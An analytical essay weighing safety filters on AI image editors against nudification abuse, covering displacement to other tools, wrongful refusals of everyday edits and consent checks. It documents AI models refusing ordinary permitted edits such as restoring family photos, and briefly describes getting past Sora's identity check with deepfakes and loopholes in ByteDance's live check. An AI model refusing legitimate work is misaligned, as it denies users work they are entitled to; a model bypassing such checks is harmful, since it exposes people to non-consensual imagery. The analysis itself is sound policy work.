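Gemini and ChatGPT refuse requests to undress a woman in an image, but people they refuse have many alternatives. In July 2026, AI Forensics published tests of image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and let visitors try them. Seven of the nine most popular tools undressed a woman in response to a plain request, and only 3% of all the tools audited had any moderation, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

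The tools in this test ran in the cloud, so users didn't need a powerful computer or technical skill, but whoever controls the server could add a filter.

Dedicated nudification apps are easier still, because they are made to undress people and they advertise for customers. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found promotion for 54 commercial nudification apps in six Reddit communities between June and November 2025. It also cites investigations that identified more than 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, and reports since 2023 of students using nudification tools on classmates at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries. Those students were surely not all technical experts, so ordinary teenagers can find and use these alternatives.

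Ding and colleagues argue that any one of these products is only a small part of the problem. From more than a hundred sources they mapped 11 categories of technology that support AI-made NCII:

- Training datasets, AI models and the apps or websites through which people use them produce the images.
- Distribution channels, such as social networks and pornography sites, carry them to viewers.
- Online communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores help people find the tools.
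- Developer platforms and other service providers keep the tools running, and payment processors collect the money.

Restricting a mainstream editor affects only the production of images. Ding and colleagues compare the usual response to whack-a-mole, because removing one app or model leaves room for the next. In February 2018, for example, Reddit banned a community of more than 90,000 subscribers who shared face-swapped pornography, and many of them moved to a website that became the largest of its kind. Ding and colleagues also identify companies that could interfere with many tools at once, such as payment processors, which can refuse to serve a whole class of nudification apps.

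### The argument that abuse simply moves

The existence of these tools is the basis for the most common objection to restrictions on mainstream editors. It has four premises:

1. People who want to make a sexual fake will look for another tool if one refuses.
2. Other tools are available that are good enough and easy enough to use.
3. The same people will therefore make the same pictures, and as many victims will suffer.
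4. Meanwhile, filters on mainstream editors block harmless edits by honest users.

If all four are true, restrictions have a cost and protect nobody.

There is good evidence that other tools are available. *From Celebrities to Anyone* identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos on a 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. A single family of open-weight models had produced 42.7% of the images, and a single open-weight video model 66.5% of the videos. The study also found that 55.8% of the material showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Private people therefore can't rely on obscurity to protect them from users of these tools.

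#### Do abusers move?

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), the most careful study of this question, examines two events in spring 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing non-consensual intimate imagery and requires platforms to remove it. A week later, the large deepfake website that had grown after Reddit's ban shut down. If these events had deterred would-be abusers, activity on other forums should have stayed level or fallen.

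The researchers needed an estimate of what would have happened without these events. For each of three forums, they took the sections devoted to other kinds of pornography and gave each section a weight, so that the weighted average matched activity in the section for fakes before 28 April. This is called a synthetic control. The estimated effect in any later week is

effect = y − (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

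where y is the number of posts in the section for fakes, each x is the number in another section, and each w is that section's weight. The researchers then repeated the calculation for the other sections, as if each had been the one affected, to see how often a gap as striking arose by chance.

| Forum and section | Average weekly change in posts | Probability of a gap this striking by chance |
|---|---|---|
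| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 10% |
| Site A, fakes | +737 | 3.7% |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 2.0% |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 53.5% |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 16.7% |

Activity rose in the sections most closely tied to AI fakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved abuse between websites without reducing it. The 4chan result looks weak partly because the test had only nine sections to compare, so the lowest probability it could produce was 10%.

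I would be cautious about the conclusion for other reasons.

Activity on Site A began to climb in mid-March, before the House vote. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, just before the period the study compares. The comparison sections also contain little AI material, so if AI fakes were becoming more popular everywhere in 2025, that growth would look like an effect of the law and the closure.

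The study also tested the loss of a place to share pictures, not a restriction on an image editor. Its subjects had already joined a forum for sexual fakes. Someone who types a request under a stranger's photograph on X may never have looked for such a forum.

Medeiros and colleagues saw a similar pattern after a large model-sharing website removed models of real people in May 2025. Mentions of tools and other resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August. They describe the rise as possible displacement, but it came two months after the removal and may have had other causes.

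#### Convenience and skill

Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for images on the 4chan board they studied, and only 62 (0.4%) received a reply that supplied one. Many people evidently wanted sexual fakes and either couldn't make them or didn't want to make the effort. They wouldn't have needed to ask strangers if other tools were as convenient as a mainstream editor.

The true rate may be higher, because the software that labelled the posts missed some replies and people may have sent pictures privately. Some disappointed users presumably went on to a commercial app. Inconvenience only delayed others, who learned to make fakes themselves. Of 172 named users who posted such content, 71 had started out in other roles, and 40 of those had first exchanged posts with someone who taught the methods.

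Grok accounted for 12.9% of all mentions of AI models on this board, where skilled users gather, even before the editing feature of December 2025. People with access to unrestricted tools were still interested in a mainstream one, presumably because it took less effort.

#### Scale

Mainstream access seems to have increased abuse. The alternatives already existed in December 2025, so anyone determined to undress a stranger in a photograph could have done it before Grok made it easy. Yet Oh found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok, while the five other leading websites for such content averaged 79. Even if that average is for each site, Grok produced about 17 times as many as all five together.

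This comparison leaves out apps that deliver pictures privately, which could be producing many pictures out of public view. Some of Grok's users may also have switched from those apps. Only a great deal of switching could explain the surge, however, and many requests seem to imitate what other people were posting. In one hour on 7 January, CIR collected more than 1,600 requests for abusive edits, and more than half used similar or repeated wording.

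CIR also argues that basic safeguards work, since ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana have been "far less visibly abused at scale". But those products return pictures in private, so outsiders wouldn't see most of the abuse. Ding and colleagues cite reporting that people have used both ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis. The contrast with Grok is some evidence that safeguards work, but it reflects Grok's public posting of images as well as the other products' better filters.

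#### Distribution

Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that someone making a sexual fake used to go through: find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the picture privately and publish it. Grok combined these steps because the photograph was already on X and Grok posted the result as a reply, where the victim and everyone else reading the thread could see it.

Restrictions that push users to private apps can reduce harm even when they don't reduce the number of pictures. A user who makes a picture in a private app has to post it from their own account, which X can suspend. Some will do so, but others will keep the picture to themselves, which spares the victim public humiliation.

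#### Casual and repeat offenders

Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 confirmed cases to 839 users. The 669 users who appeared only once accounted for 43.8% of the cases. The other 170 accounted for 56.2%, and the nine most active users for about a fifth.

People who make one such request seem less likely to install special software after a refusal. But the sample contained only some of Grok's conversations, so a user who appeared once may have made many more requests. These users had also kept using Grok after X put the editor behind a paywall, so they were probably more committed than users in early January.

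Closing the repeat offenders' accounts may reduce abuse more than refusing their individual requests. CIR points out that the paywall makes bans harder to evade, because a banned subscriber needs new payment details to return, although X also accepts cryptocurrency. Critics objected that X was charging for abuse, and AI Forensics wrote that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". A paywall can make abusers easier to trace while still earning X money from those whom the filters miss.

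### How much displacement would make restrictions pointless

The claim that restrictions protect nobody requires every blocked abuser to succeed elsewhere. If a filter blocks B abusive edits and a share d of them happen anyway with another tool, it prevents

B × (1 − d)

abusive pictures. This is zero only if d is exactly 1. None of these studies measures d for an image editor, but the unanswered requests on 4chan and the size of the Grok surge both suggest that it is well below 1 for casual users. For experienced users of open-weight models, it may be close to 1.

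Displacement still affects whether a filter prevents enough abuse to justify blocking harmless edits. Out of a million edits, the hypothetical filter described earlier blocked 4,800 abusive ones and 35,820 harmless ones.

| Share of blocked abuse that happens elsewhere (d) | Abusive pictures prevented | Harmless edits blocked for each one prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,800 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 2,400 | 15 |
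| 90% | 480 | 75 |

Even at 90%, the filter would prevent 480 sexual or otherwise abusive pictures per million edits, but it would also block 75 honest requests for each abusive picture it prevented. The objection is therefore stronger against a broad ban on editing people than against a narrow filter for nudification, because honest users would lose less under the narrow filter.

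## Everyday photo edits that are lost

How much honest users lose depends on which edits they want. The best records of what people want come from Reddit, where users post a photograph and describe a change, and volunteers or paid retouchers make it.

### What people ask for

*REALEDIT* (Sushko, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) collects requests that people posted between 2012 and 2021 in two Reddit communities, one for general photo editing and one for restoring old pictures. Each of its more than 57,000 examples contains the original picture, the request and one to five human edits. A language model shortened the requests, which often came with a personal story, and sorted them by type.

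*Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* (Taesiri, Bolton et al., 2025) analysed 82,976 requests from the general community, dating from 2013 to early 2025. A language model labelled the requests, and a manual check of a sample of 100 found mistakes in about 5% of the labels.

| Change requested | Sushko and colleagues | Taesiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Remove something | 31.9% | 32.9% |
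| Improve sharpness, light or contrast | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Add something | 12.5% | 12.3% |
| Change a colour | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| Repair damage such as creases and stains | 9.7% | No separate category |
| Replace something | 8.4% | 7.1% |

Most of these requests are modest. Taesiri and colleagues classified 55.5% as leaving little room for creativity, such as removing a signpost, and only 16.3% as open to many different results. Requests about families peaked around the winter holidays.

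Sushko and colleagues examined a sample of 500 photographs and found that people were the main subject in about 55%. In the other study, 53.5% of requests concerned people, their bodies or their clothes. Both teams drew on the same community in overlapping years, so the similar figures are weaker evidence than they would be from separate sources. A rule that excluded every photograph of a person would block roughly half of these users' requests.

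A filter aimed at nudification could block a much smaller share of requests. Changes to body parts or clothing made up about 15% of requests in both collections, and many of those were for edits like removing acne before posting a picture.

Neither collection can show what share of edits is abusive. Sushko and colleagues removed explicit pictures, and someone planning to make a fake nude of a classmate is unlikely to ask for help in a public forum that forbids it. Reddit's users are also mostly young, male and Western.

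Companies publish image totals but rarely separate edits from new pictures. Google did so in September 2025, when it said Nano Banana had edited more than 200 million images within two weeks of its release (Android Central, *Google says 'Nano Banana' drove in over 10 million new users*). By May 2026, Google's Nano Banana models had generated more than 50 billion images (Neowin, *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each*, 2026). In August 2026, Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* said the app was producing over 150 million images a day. None of these figures shows how many pictures began as a photograph of a person.

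Users of chat assistants also seem to request playful edits more often than people on Reddit do. Turning oneself into a figurine was among the most popular uses of Nano Banana in its first weeks. According to FutureFive Australia, OpenAI's top five kinds of image request in Australia included fashion portraits, but also basic photo enhancement. The Reddit figures are therefore a good guide to the edits people cared about enough to ask a stranger for, but less so to everything they ask ChatGPT for.

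### How well AI does the work

Users lose little when a filter blocks an edit that the model would have done badly, so the harm from refusals depends partly on how well AI edits photos. Taesiri and colleagues chose 328 editing requests, split about evenly between low, medium and high creativity, and sent them to GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ByteDance's SeedEdit. They also tried 46 other AI tools on some of the requests. Then 122 people compared AI edits with human ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better met each request. Human edits won 66.0% of the votes, AI edits won 25.8%, and the rest were ties.

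The study's headline result is that AI can handle about a third of everyday requests. Taesiri and colleagues calculated it as

share handled = D₁A₁ + D₂A₂ + … + DₙAₙ

where each D is the share of requests that involve a certain action, such as deleting, and each A is the share of votes on that action in which AI won or tied. The result was 33.35%.

That figure understates how well the best AI editors did, because it pools votes for every tool, including some very weak ones. SeedEdit won or tied in about 46% of its comparisons. The standard was also high, since an AI edit that would satisfy a family still counted as a failure if a skilled retoucher's edit was better.

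The AI tools did worse on people than on animals, winning or tying 31.5% of the time on people and 41.0% on animals. They often smoothed skin without being asked, and they altered faces. When the researchers told GPT-4o to recolour a shirt several times in a row, the wearer gradually stopped looking like the same person.

These results are for models from early 2025. OpenAI says that Images 2.5 keeps people more recognisable and keeps earlier changes consistent over several edits without degrading the picture. Restoration may still lag because general-purpose editors generate a new picture instead of undoing one known kind of damage. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) points out that this makes the result less predictable. As editors improve, users lose more from each wrongful refusal.

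Refusals were not the main problem in the 2025 test. Taesiri and colleagues list at least one edit from GPT-4o for all 328 requests and from Gemini for 327. They attribute some missing edits partly to the models' safeguards. They tried each request in two wordings, so a model that refused the first could still return an edit for the second. Companies have changed their filters since the test.

### Family pictures, children and strangers

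One request in Sushko and colleagues' collection came with a photograph of the user and their mother at the grandmother's wake. The photographer had covered it in filters, and the user wanted it to look natural again so they could frame it for the mother's birthday. A ban on editing photographs of people would block this edit. A rule requiring everyone's consent would block it too, unless the user asked the mother and spoiled the surprise. The consent rule would also block a memorial portrait of the grandmother, who can no longer consent.

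Google has no published rule against restoring family photographs, but users report refusals. In *2.5 Flash Model blocking images based on content being prohibited*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user said the model refused some requests to colourise or restore old family photographs and accepted others. The user found it absurd that the model would turn the same relatives into *Simpsons*-style characters but wouldn't restore the photograph.

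The strictest rules apply to photos of children. On December 31, sswitze1 (2025) complained in *Your AI logic for user guidelines is highly flawed* that Adobe's image generator, Firefly, had refused to smooth wrinkled shirts in family portraits. Nano Banana made the edit. A reply on Adobe's forum explained that Firefly won't generate an image if the photo includes children.

Other forum members disagreed a week later, when KeenEyeD (2026), in *User guidelines AI needs a big tweak*, asked why Firefly had rejected drawings from a fire safety storybook for a video. A volunteer expert replied that Firefly makes pictures of children but won't turn them into video. KeenEyeD then made a video from another drawing of children, and concluded that the filter blocked children and fire together. Parents and teachers in this position have to work out the rule by trial and error, and they may get it wrong.

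Michael_Epstein had a similar complaint about Google's video model Veo 3. In *Safety protocols prevent the use of children*, he wrote that the model blocked videos of his grandchildren and one of an AI-generated boy riding a bicycle in a park. Rules for video are often stricter than those for photographs, so this case is weak evidence about still pictures.

Removing a stranger from the background is one of the most common reasons for editing a photograph. About 40% of the deletions that Taesiri and colleagues counted involved people. Only a ban on all photographs of people, or a rule requiring consent for every edit, forbids it. The consent rule works badly here because it requires a stranger's consent even to remove their likeness from somebody else's picture. There are exceptions, since removing a person can also hide that they were present.

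### Headshots, clothes and hair

Turning a selfie into a headshot raises few problems, because the user is the person pictured. Google Photos has a template for it, one of several that Deccan Herald says are based on popular edits. A general ban on editing faces would block this edit, and a faulty filter can too. A Gemini subscriber complained in *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn* that the model wouldn't correct the colours or change the background of a personal photograph, with no reason given. The user later reported that the problem had gone away within 48 hours.

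In *Image generation keeps failing with ‘Content blocked’*, Terry_Mingle wanted new poses for a fashion model in a virtual pageant. A reply on Google's forum said that the system treats pictures of real people as sensitive and suggested stylised ones, which don't help anyone who needs a headshot. Yet Google (2026) announced in January that Google Photos users in India can remove a friend's sunglasses, open their eyes or make them smile. The risk to the person pictured does not easily explain why a filter stops someone changing a background when another product from the same company changes a friend's expression.

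Filters that guard against nudification can also block edits that let people try on clothes. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a developer described building a tool that shows users in clothes they are thinking of buying. It worked for office wear and hiking gear but often failed for sleepwear and beachwear, even when the instructions ruled out anything sexual. Such requests are hard to filter because a woman choosing a swimsuit would send much the same request as a man putting a colleague in one. Trying on a new hairstyle doesn't raise this problem, and only the broadest rules block it.

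Several people in the fashion trade made similar complaints in *Nano Banana Pro*, another thread on the forum. One seller of lingerie and sleepwear found that even requests without a photograph failed. A swimwear designer said the filter had flagged a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Much of this concerns invented fashion models, so it is better evidence of how filters treat clothing than of how they treat photographs of real people.

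### Jokes, news photographs and medicine

Satire is most at risk from rules on public figures, but models can also refuse edits for private jokes and memes. In *Nano Banana is unusable because of the new safety filters*, a user wanted to illustrate a blog post about which way round a toilet roll should hang by putting a roll in the hand of the girl who smiles in front of a burning house in a well-known meme. Google's model refused. The meme shows a real child near a fire, so a filter that detects both would flag it, though people who know the meme would get the joke.

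A newspaper might want to blur the face of a witness or victim before publishing a photograph. Rules about consent and public figures could prevent the edit, and so could a filter that reacts to violence in the picture, as Yang and colleagues' tests suggest. But face-blurring software has existed for a long time and is easy to find, so journalists lose less when an edit is blocked than families do when a restoration fails.

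Medical uses are less well documented. The reconstructive surgeon who used DALL·E 2 to help patients picture their results lost that option when OpenAI banned realistic faces. For a surgeon who reconstructs breasts, a nudity filter would be a bigger obstacle than a ban on faces. Editing by instruction can also help people with disabilities. Google Photos accepts spoken requests, which could let someone who can't control a mouse brighten a picture without help. Any rule that blocks edits to photos of people also blocks these users from making them, even though no rule is aimed at them.

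### How far to trust the complaints

These threads show that wrongful refusals happen, but not how often. People who got the picture they wanted had no reason to post, and most of those who didn't probably gave up without posting. Many posters are developers or paying customers, who are more likely than casual users to know the forum exists.

Users also can't see why a request failed, and their guesses may be wrong. The thread with the family snaps was started by a company whose software reads receipts. It believed Gemini was rejecting any picture with a hand or finger in it, but when a member of the support team ran one of its images, the model processed it normally. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow* (2026), a subscriber listed text requests that had failed since 15 July, including a businesswoman in an office and a woman holding books. "Farmer in a wheat field" also failed, while a smiling woman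 on a white background was accepted, so the failures don't seem to come from a filter on women.

The measured filter error rates discussed earlier are better evidence of how often edits are lost. The complaints are more useful for showing which edits people minded losing and what they did next.

### Who bears the cost

Parents take many photographs of their children, and one child in a group can bring a whole family portrait under the stricter rules. Those rules also protect their children, so many parents may accept restrictions on edits that change a child's body or clothes. The benefit to a family is less clear when a filter refuses to smooth wrinkles in their shirts.

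Women are affected more than men both when filters miss abuse and when they reject harmless photos. Swimsuits and nightgowns are ordinary clothes, and a woman whose photo is rejected because she is wearing one may reasonably feel that her body is being treated as the problem.

Small businesses lose money when AI tools refuse these edits. The sellers on Google's forum said AI had spared them the cost of models, studios and reshoots, and one said the refusals meant going back to slow, expensive photo shoots. Large retailers can absorb that expense more easily. But some of the money sellers saved would otherwise have gone to models and photographers, so the overall loss is smaller than the sellers' loss.

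The lingerie seller argued that blanket restrictions move "the cost of edge-case abuse" onto ordinary users, and asked Google to return to the filter settings it had used before 20 January. X had announced its block on editing real people into revealing clothes six days before that date, and another user suspected that the Grok scandal had frightened Google. If so, Google restricted its own customers because of abuse on a competitor's product. The timing fits that explanation, but nobody at Google confirmed it.

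A developer complained in *Image Generation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the company's service had rejected edits to harmless photographs and charged for them anyway.

People who can't afford a retoucher may lose the most when a model refuses to restore a photograph, because wealthier families can send the picture to a professional instead. Many of those who asked Reddit users to restore old photographs offered money, and Sushko and colleagues argue that AI editing would let people who can't pay document their family histories too.

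### Other ways to get the edit

A skilled person can do most of these edits by hand. Touch-ups without AI often take several tools and a lot of time, according to *A Value-Oriented Investigation of Photoshop's Generative Fill* (2024), a study of how people use Photoshop's AI feature. Brightening a dark photograph is easy in any phone's editing app, but most people can't rebuild a face in a torn photograph.

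Human editors were better than the AI tools of early 2025. Unlike filters, they can also read the story about the wake or ask what a picture is for. But the general Reddit community receives only about 141 requests a day, and the Gemini app makes roughly a million times as many images, so volunteers could not take on even a small fraction of that work.

Asking Reddit for an edit also means showing a private photograph to a community of 1.7 million people. Researchers have gathered many such pictures into datasets. Sushko and colleagues publish links instead of copies, so a picture disappears from their dataset when its owner deletes it, but anyone who saw it earlier could have saved it. A parent who posts a child's portrait because an AI editor refused to edit it may expose the child to more risk than the edit would have.

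The easiest substitute is another AI model. sswitze1 only had to switch from Firefly to Nano Banana. Sometimes the same model is stricter on one platform than on another, and txiawd (2026) complained that Firefly rejects requests that OpenAI's model accepts on OpenAI's own platform. A storyteller in the lingerie seller's thread had moved to Alibaba's Qwen and advised others to cancel their Google subscriptions. Alibaba's service was far more lenient than Google's in Yang and colleagues' tests. Over-strict filters can therefore send paying customers to companies that do less to prevent abuse, and give the stricter companies a commercial reason to loosen their filters.

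### Weighing a lost edit against a sexual fake

As defenders of strict filters can point out, refusing an edit, such as smoothing a wrinkled shirt, almost always does much less harm than allowing a sexual fake. But a filter doesn't trade one edit for one fake, so a fair comparison also has to count how many edits it blocks and how many fakes it prevents.

It also has to treat substitutes evenly. People who dismiss a refused restoration because the family can use another tool should accept that an abuser can do the same, and people who say that abusers just move elsewhere should accept it of families. Suppose a filter blocks B abusive edits and H harmless ones. A share d of the abuse happens anyway with another tool, and a share s of the harmless edits does too. The filter does more good than harm if

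B × (1 − d) × a > H × (1 − s) × v

where a is the average harm of an abusive picture and v is the average loss from a harmless edit that never happens. This leaves out the nuisance of switching tools. With the 4,800 abusive and 35,820 harmless blocks in the hypothetical million edits used earlier, the table gives the number of times worse an abusive picture must be than a lost edit for the filter to break even.

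| Share of abuse that happens elsewhere | No harmless edits happen elsewhere | Half do | 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 75 | 37 | 7.5 |

If abusers and honest users find other tools at the same rate, the answer is 7.5 whatever that rate is. The filter looks worst if abusers keep looking for other tools and families give up, which is more plausible for experienced abusers than for casual ones.

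Even 75 is a small number if the lost edits are trivial. Some people would reject the comparison altogether because they don't think any number of trivial annoyances can add up to one grave violation. However, the averages obscure differences between cases, since some of the abusive pictures are merely offensive and some of the harmless edits matter a great deal to the user.

One argument for filters is that a user who is refused still has the original photograph and can try another tool or a later model, whereas a fake that has spread can't be recalled. But some edits have a deadline, such as a portrait for a funeral on Friday or for a dying grandmother.

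It is also easier to justify causing honest users some inconvenience than letting a stranger be undressed in a fake image. Neither has done anything wrong, but honest users benefit from the edits that go through, while the person in a sexual fake took no part in the decision and gains nothing from the editor.

None of this justifies a refusal that prevents no abuse. Loosening a filter for swimwear would probably let some sexual fakes through, so it is fair to compare a lost edit with a sexual fake in that case. Repairing a crease or removing a passer-by from a holiday photo gives an abuser almost nothing, provided the system checks the finished picture. OpenAI says it has begun to judge its safeguards more by the real risk of harmful output and less by whether a request matches a forbidden category. Under that approach, a company would have to show what harm it prevented by refusing to restore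 a photo.

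## Consent of the person in the photograph

A company could safely allow many of the edits it now refuses if it knew the person in the photograph had agreed to them. Companies have tried four ways to check for consent: taking the user's word, letting people enrol their own faces, letting people opt out, and comparing a live selfie with the uploaded picture. The best-documented case is Sora, OpenAI's video app, which began with enrolment and later also took the user's word. OpenAI's rules for Sora were tighter than those for its image generators because video with sound is more realistic, but still photographs raise the same problem of consent.

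### Taking the user's word

An attestation is a user's declaration, usually made by ticking a box, that the people pictured have agreed. By March 2026, Sora accepted a photograph of family or friends if the user attested that everyone in it had consented and that the user had the right to upload it, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*.

The person in the photograph plays no part in this procedure, so a user who wants to humiliate a colleague can simply tick the box to claim consent. Well-meaning users may also tick it without asking anyone. For a father who wants to animate a picture of a birthday party, asking eight guests takes far longer than ticking a box.

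An attestation is still useful because it tells users that they need consent. It also makes it easier for the company to close the account of someone who lied, since that person can't claim not to have known the rule. Nobody knows how many people it deters. OpenAI's description of the rule includes no figure for false declarations, and the company would struggle to produce one without contacting the people pictured.

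OpenAI seems not to have trusted the declaration much. It applied stricter limits to videos made from uploaded photographs than to videos of people who had enrolled their own faces, and even stricter limits if the photograph included a child or someone who looked young.

### Enrolling one's own face

When Sora launched on 30 September 2025, users did not have to attest that the people in their photographs had consented. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says the company restricted uploads of images showing a photorealistic person and blocked videos of real people, except those who had enrolled through a feature called cameos (later renamed characters).

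To enrol, users recited a series of numbers into the camera and moved their heads as the app instructed, according to Platformer. OpenAI used the recording to check that a live person was present and to reproduce that person's face and voice.

Enrolled users could choose who could use their likeness: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers, or everyone, according to OpenAI's *Characters*. They could also write instructions about how they appeared, such as never in violent or political videos, or always in a felt hat. They could withdraw access at any time and see and delete any video that included them, even another user's unpublished draft, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that the app notified people when someone used their likeness. By March 2026, users could also turn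 on a stricter mode that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

The most unusual of these controls was the ability to see other people's drafts. When a stranger edits a photograph of someone in ChatGPT, that person normally finds out only if the stranger shares the result.

#### What went wrong

*OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the security company Reality Defender got past Sora's identity check within 24 hours. Its researchers used public footage of chief executives and entertainers from earnings calls and interviews, and succeeded with every person they tried to impersonate. Reality Defender's head said "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated deepfake system and that it was strengthening the check.

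Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it has an interest in making the attack sound easy, but OpenAI didn't deny in its reply that the attack worked. The method may be harder to use against someone who rarely appears on video, though a former partner may have hours of footage of them.

Sora also generated videos of people who had never enrolled. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported that users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston during the invitation-only launch, and that he complained to his union, SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI called these "unintentional generations" and tightened its filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. An enrolment system protects people who haven't enrolled only if the software can recognise and block them, and here it failed to block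 a well-known actor.

Other problems arose from permissions that worked as designed. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let everyone use her likeness, then found that a stranger had made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's profile contained only videos of pregnant women, and Notopoulos recognised them as fetish content. Willison (2025), in *26th October 2025*, doubted that any classifier could protect people from this, given how many fetishes there are. In OpenAI's tests, Sora's output filters caught 98.4% of sexual content that used someone's likeness and let through 97.6% of harmless content. A video of a clothed pregnant woman would normally count as harmless, so even a filter with perfect scores on that test could have allowed it.

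Notopoulos had agreed in advance to let anyone make videos with her likeness, without knowing what they would ask for. The boxer Jake Paul also opened his likeness to all users and later threatened to sue over some of the results, according to Scientific American.

Developers who built on Sora had the opposite problem, because their apps couldn't make videos of their own users even when those users consented. At the time, OpenAI rejected any image developers uploaded that contained a human face and prohibited them from generating real people. In *Sora 2 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asked for access to cameos.

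#### Why Sora closed

OpenAI described its attestation rule on 23 March 2026 and announced the next day that it was closing Sora, so there is little record of how the rule worked in practice. The app and website shut on 26 April, and nobody can enrol a face in Sora any more. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the developer service.

OpenAI's closure of the Sora app is weak evidence about whether a product with enrolment can survive, because the consent rule may not have caused it. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) says that interest fell after OpenAI stopped users from making celebrity videos without express consent, but Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) cites the large amount of computing power that Sora used while OpenAI was short of it. The evidence is especially weak for photo editing,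 where people mostly want to change pictures of themselves and their families.

### Opting out

Under an opt-out policy, a company treats people as consenting until they object. OpenAI's list for public figures worked this way, and in July 2026 Meta tried the same approach with ordinary people. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) presented a model that could blend several photographs into a new picture. Users could include any adult with a public Instagram account by tagging the account, and Meta didn't notify that person, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

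Instagram users could change a setting to stop Muse Image from using their photographs, but it applied only to later posts, so existing public photographs stayed available (tbreak, *Meta's Muse Image lets people tag your Instagram in AI prompts*). Opting out also didn't delete images that others had already made, according to TechSpot's *Meta's new AI tool can generate images of you* (2026). Meta had excluded private accounts and those of under-18s from the start.

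Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after launching it. The company said it had meant to give people control over the use of their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark", according to Euronext's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

Meta's system was technically simple because it only had to look up an account's setting. However, that setting didn't cover photographs of the person on other accounts. A woman could opt out and still appear in her sister's public photographs, which other users could tag. To honour her refusal everywhere, Meta would have to store a numerical description of her face and compare it with every picture that users submit. People who wanted to avoid the image generator would then have to give Meta their biometric data.

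People also can't opt out of uses they don't know about. In 2025, SAG-AFTRA argued that rights holders can't feasibly find every use of their material in Sora (MPR News, 2025). Most people also lack the unions and agents that can search on an actor's behalf.

#### Other people in a photo library

Gemini's use of Google Photos, which PhotoWorkout described in 2026, requires the account holder to opt in. This looks stricter, but Google doesn't ask the other people in the photos for consent. When a mother lets Gemini make new pictures from her library, her choice also covers her children, their friends at a birthday party and her ex-husband.

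In Google's defence, the feature gives the mother no new power over the people in her photographs, since she could already upload one to an image editor by hand. But it removes the step where she would choose a photograph of a particular person and might wonder whether that person would mind. Few people would want Google to require more than her permission for a picture of her children on a pirate ship, but Google cannot tell from her permission whether her former husband would accept a picture of himself.

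### Matching a live selfie to the photograph

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses a stronger check for its video model Seedance 2.0. In February 2026 it stopped users from using photographs or videos of real people as references, after concern that the model could produce someone's voice from a picture of their face. At the same time it gave two of its apps a live check in which users recorded their own face and voice, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026).

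ByteDance has since offered a way to use photographs of real people. *Unlock Seedance2.0 Real Human Video Generation* explains the steps for users of ComfyUI, a program for building image and video workflows. The user uploads a portrait and receives a link. Whoever opens the link completes a check, run by ByteDance, that takes less than 30 seconds. ByteDance then issues one identification code for the person and another for the picture. APIYI, the reseller, says in a guide that the person pictured should do the check on their own phone, and that each later photograph must match the verified face.

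Requiring a live check of the person in the photograph would defeat the most common misuse of Grok on X, because a stranger can't make the woman in a photograph complete the check on her phone. He might imitate her with a live deepfake, as Reality Defender did to pass Sora's check, but that takes more effort than most casual abusers seem willing to make.

The check is weaker against someone the photographed person knows. According to ComfyUI, a user can save the person's code and upload more photographs of them without another check. Suppose a woman verifies her face so that her boyfriend can make a birthday video. If they separate, he still has the code, and new pictures of her will match the verified face, so he could make another video without her consent.

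APIYI's guide tells users to submit AI-generated people through a separate route that needs no authorisation. A user could try to submit a real person's photograph this way, because software can't reliably tell a convincing AI-made portrait from a photograph.

### What verification costs in privacy

A live check requires people to give a company a recording of their face, and sometimes their voice. If the recording leaks, they can't change their face as they could a password. The company could reduce the risk by comparing the recording with the photograph and deleting both straight away. But it would then have to repeat the check for every edit, an inconvenience that ByteDance's saved codes are meant to avoid.

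Companies could instead verify the user. Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, told Ostrovsky that platforms should adopt better "know-your-customer" schemes, in which people sign in with verified identification. This would help the police trace whoever made an illegal picture, but it wouldn't show that the person in the photograph had consented. Heiding acknowledged that users would lose their anonymity, which Western societies value. Those users would include millions who only want to brighten a picture, and the loss would be most serious for people with a good reason to hide their identity, such as someone who has fled a violent partner.

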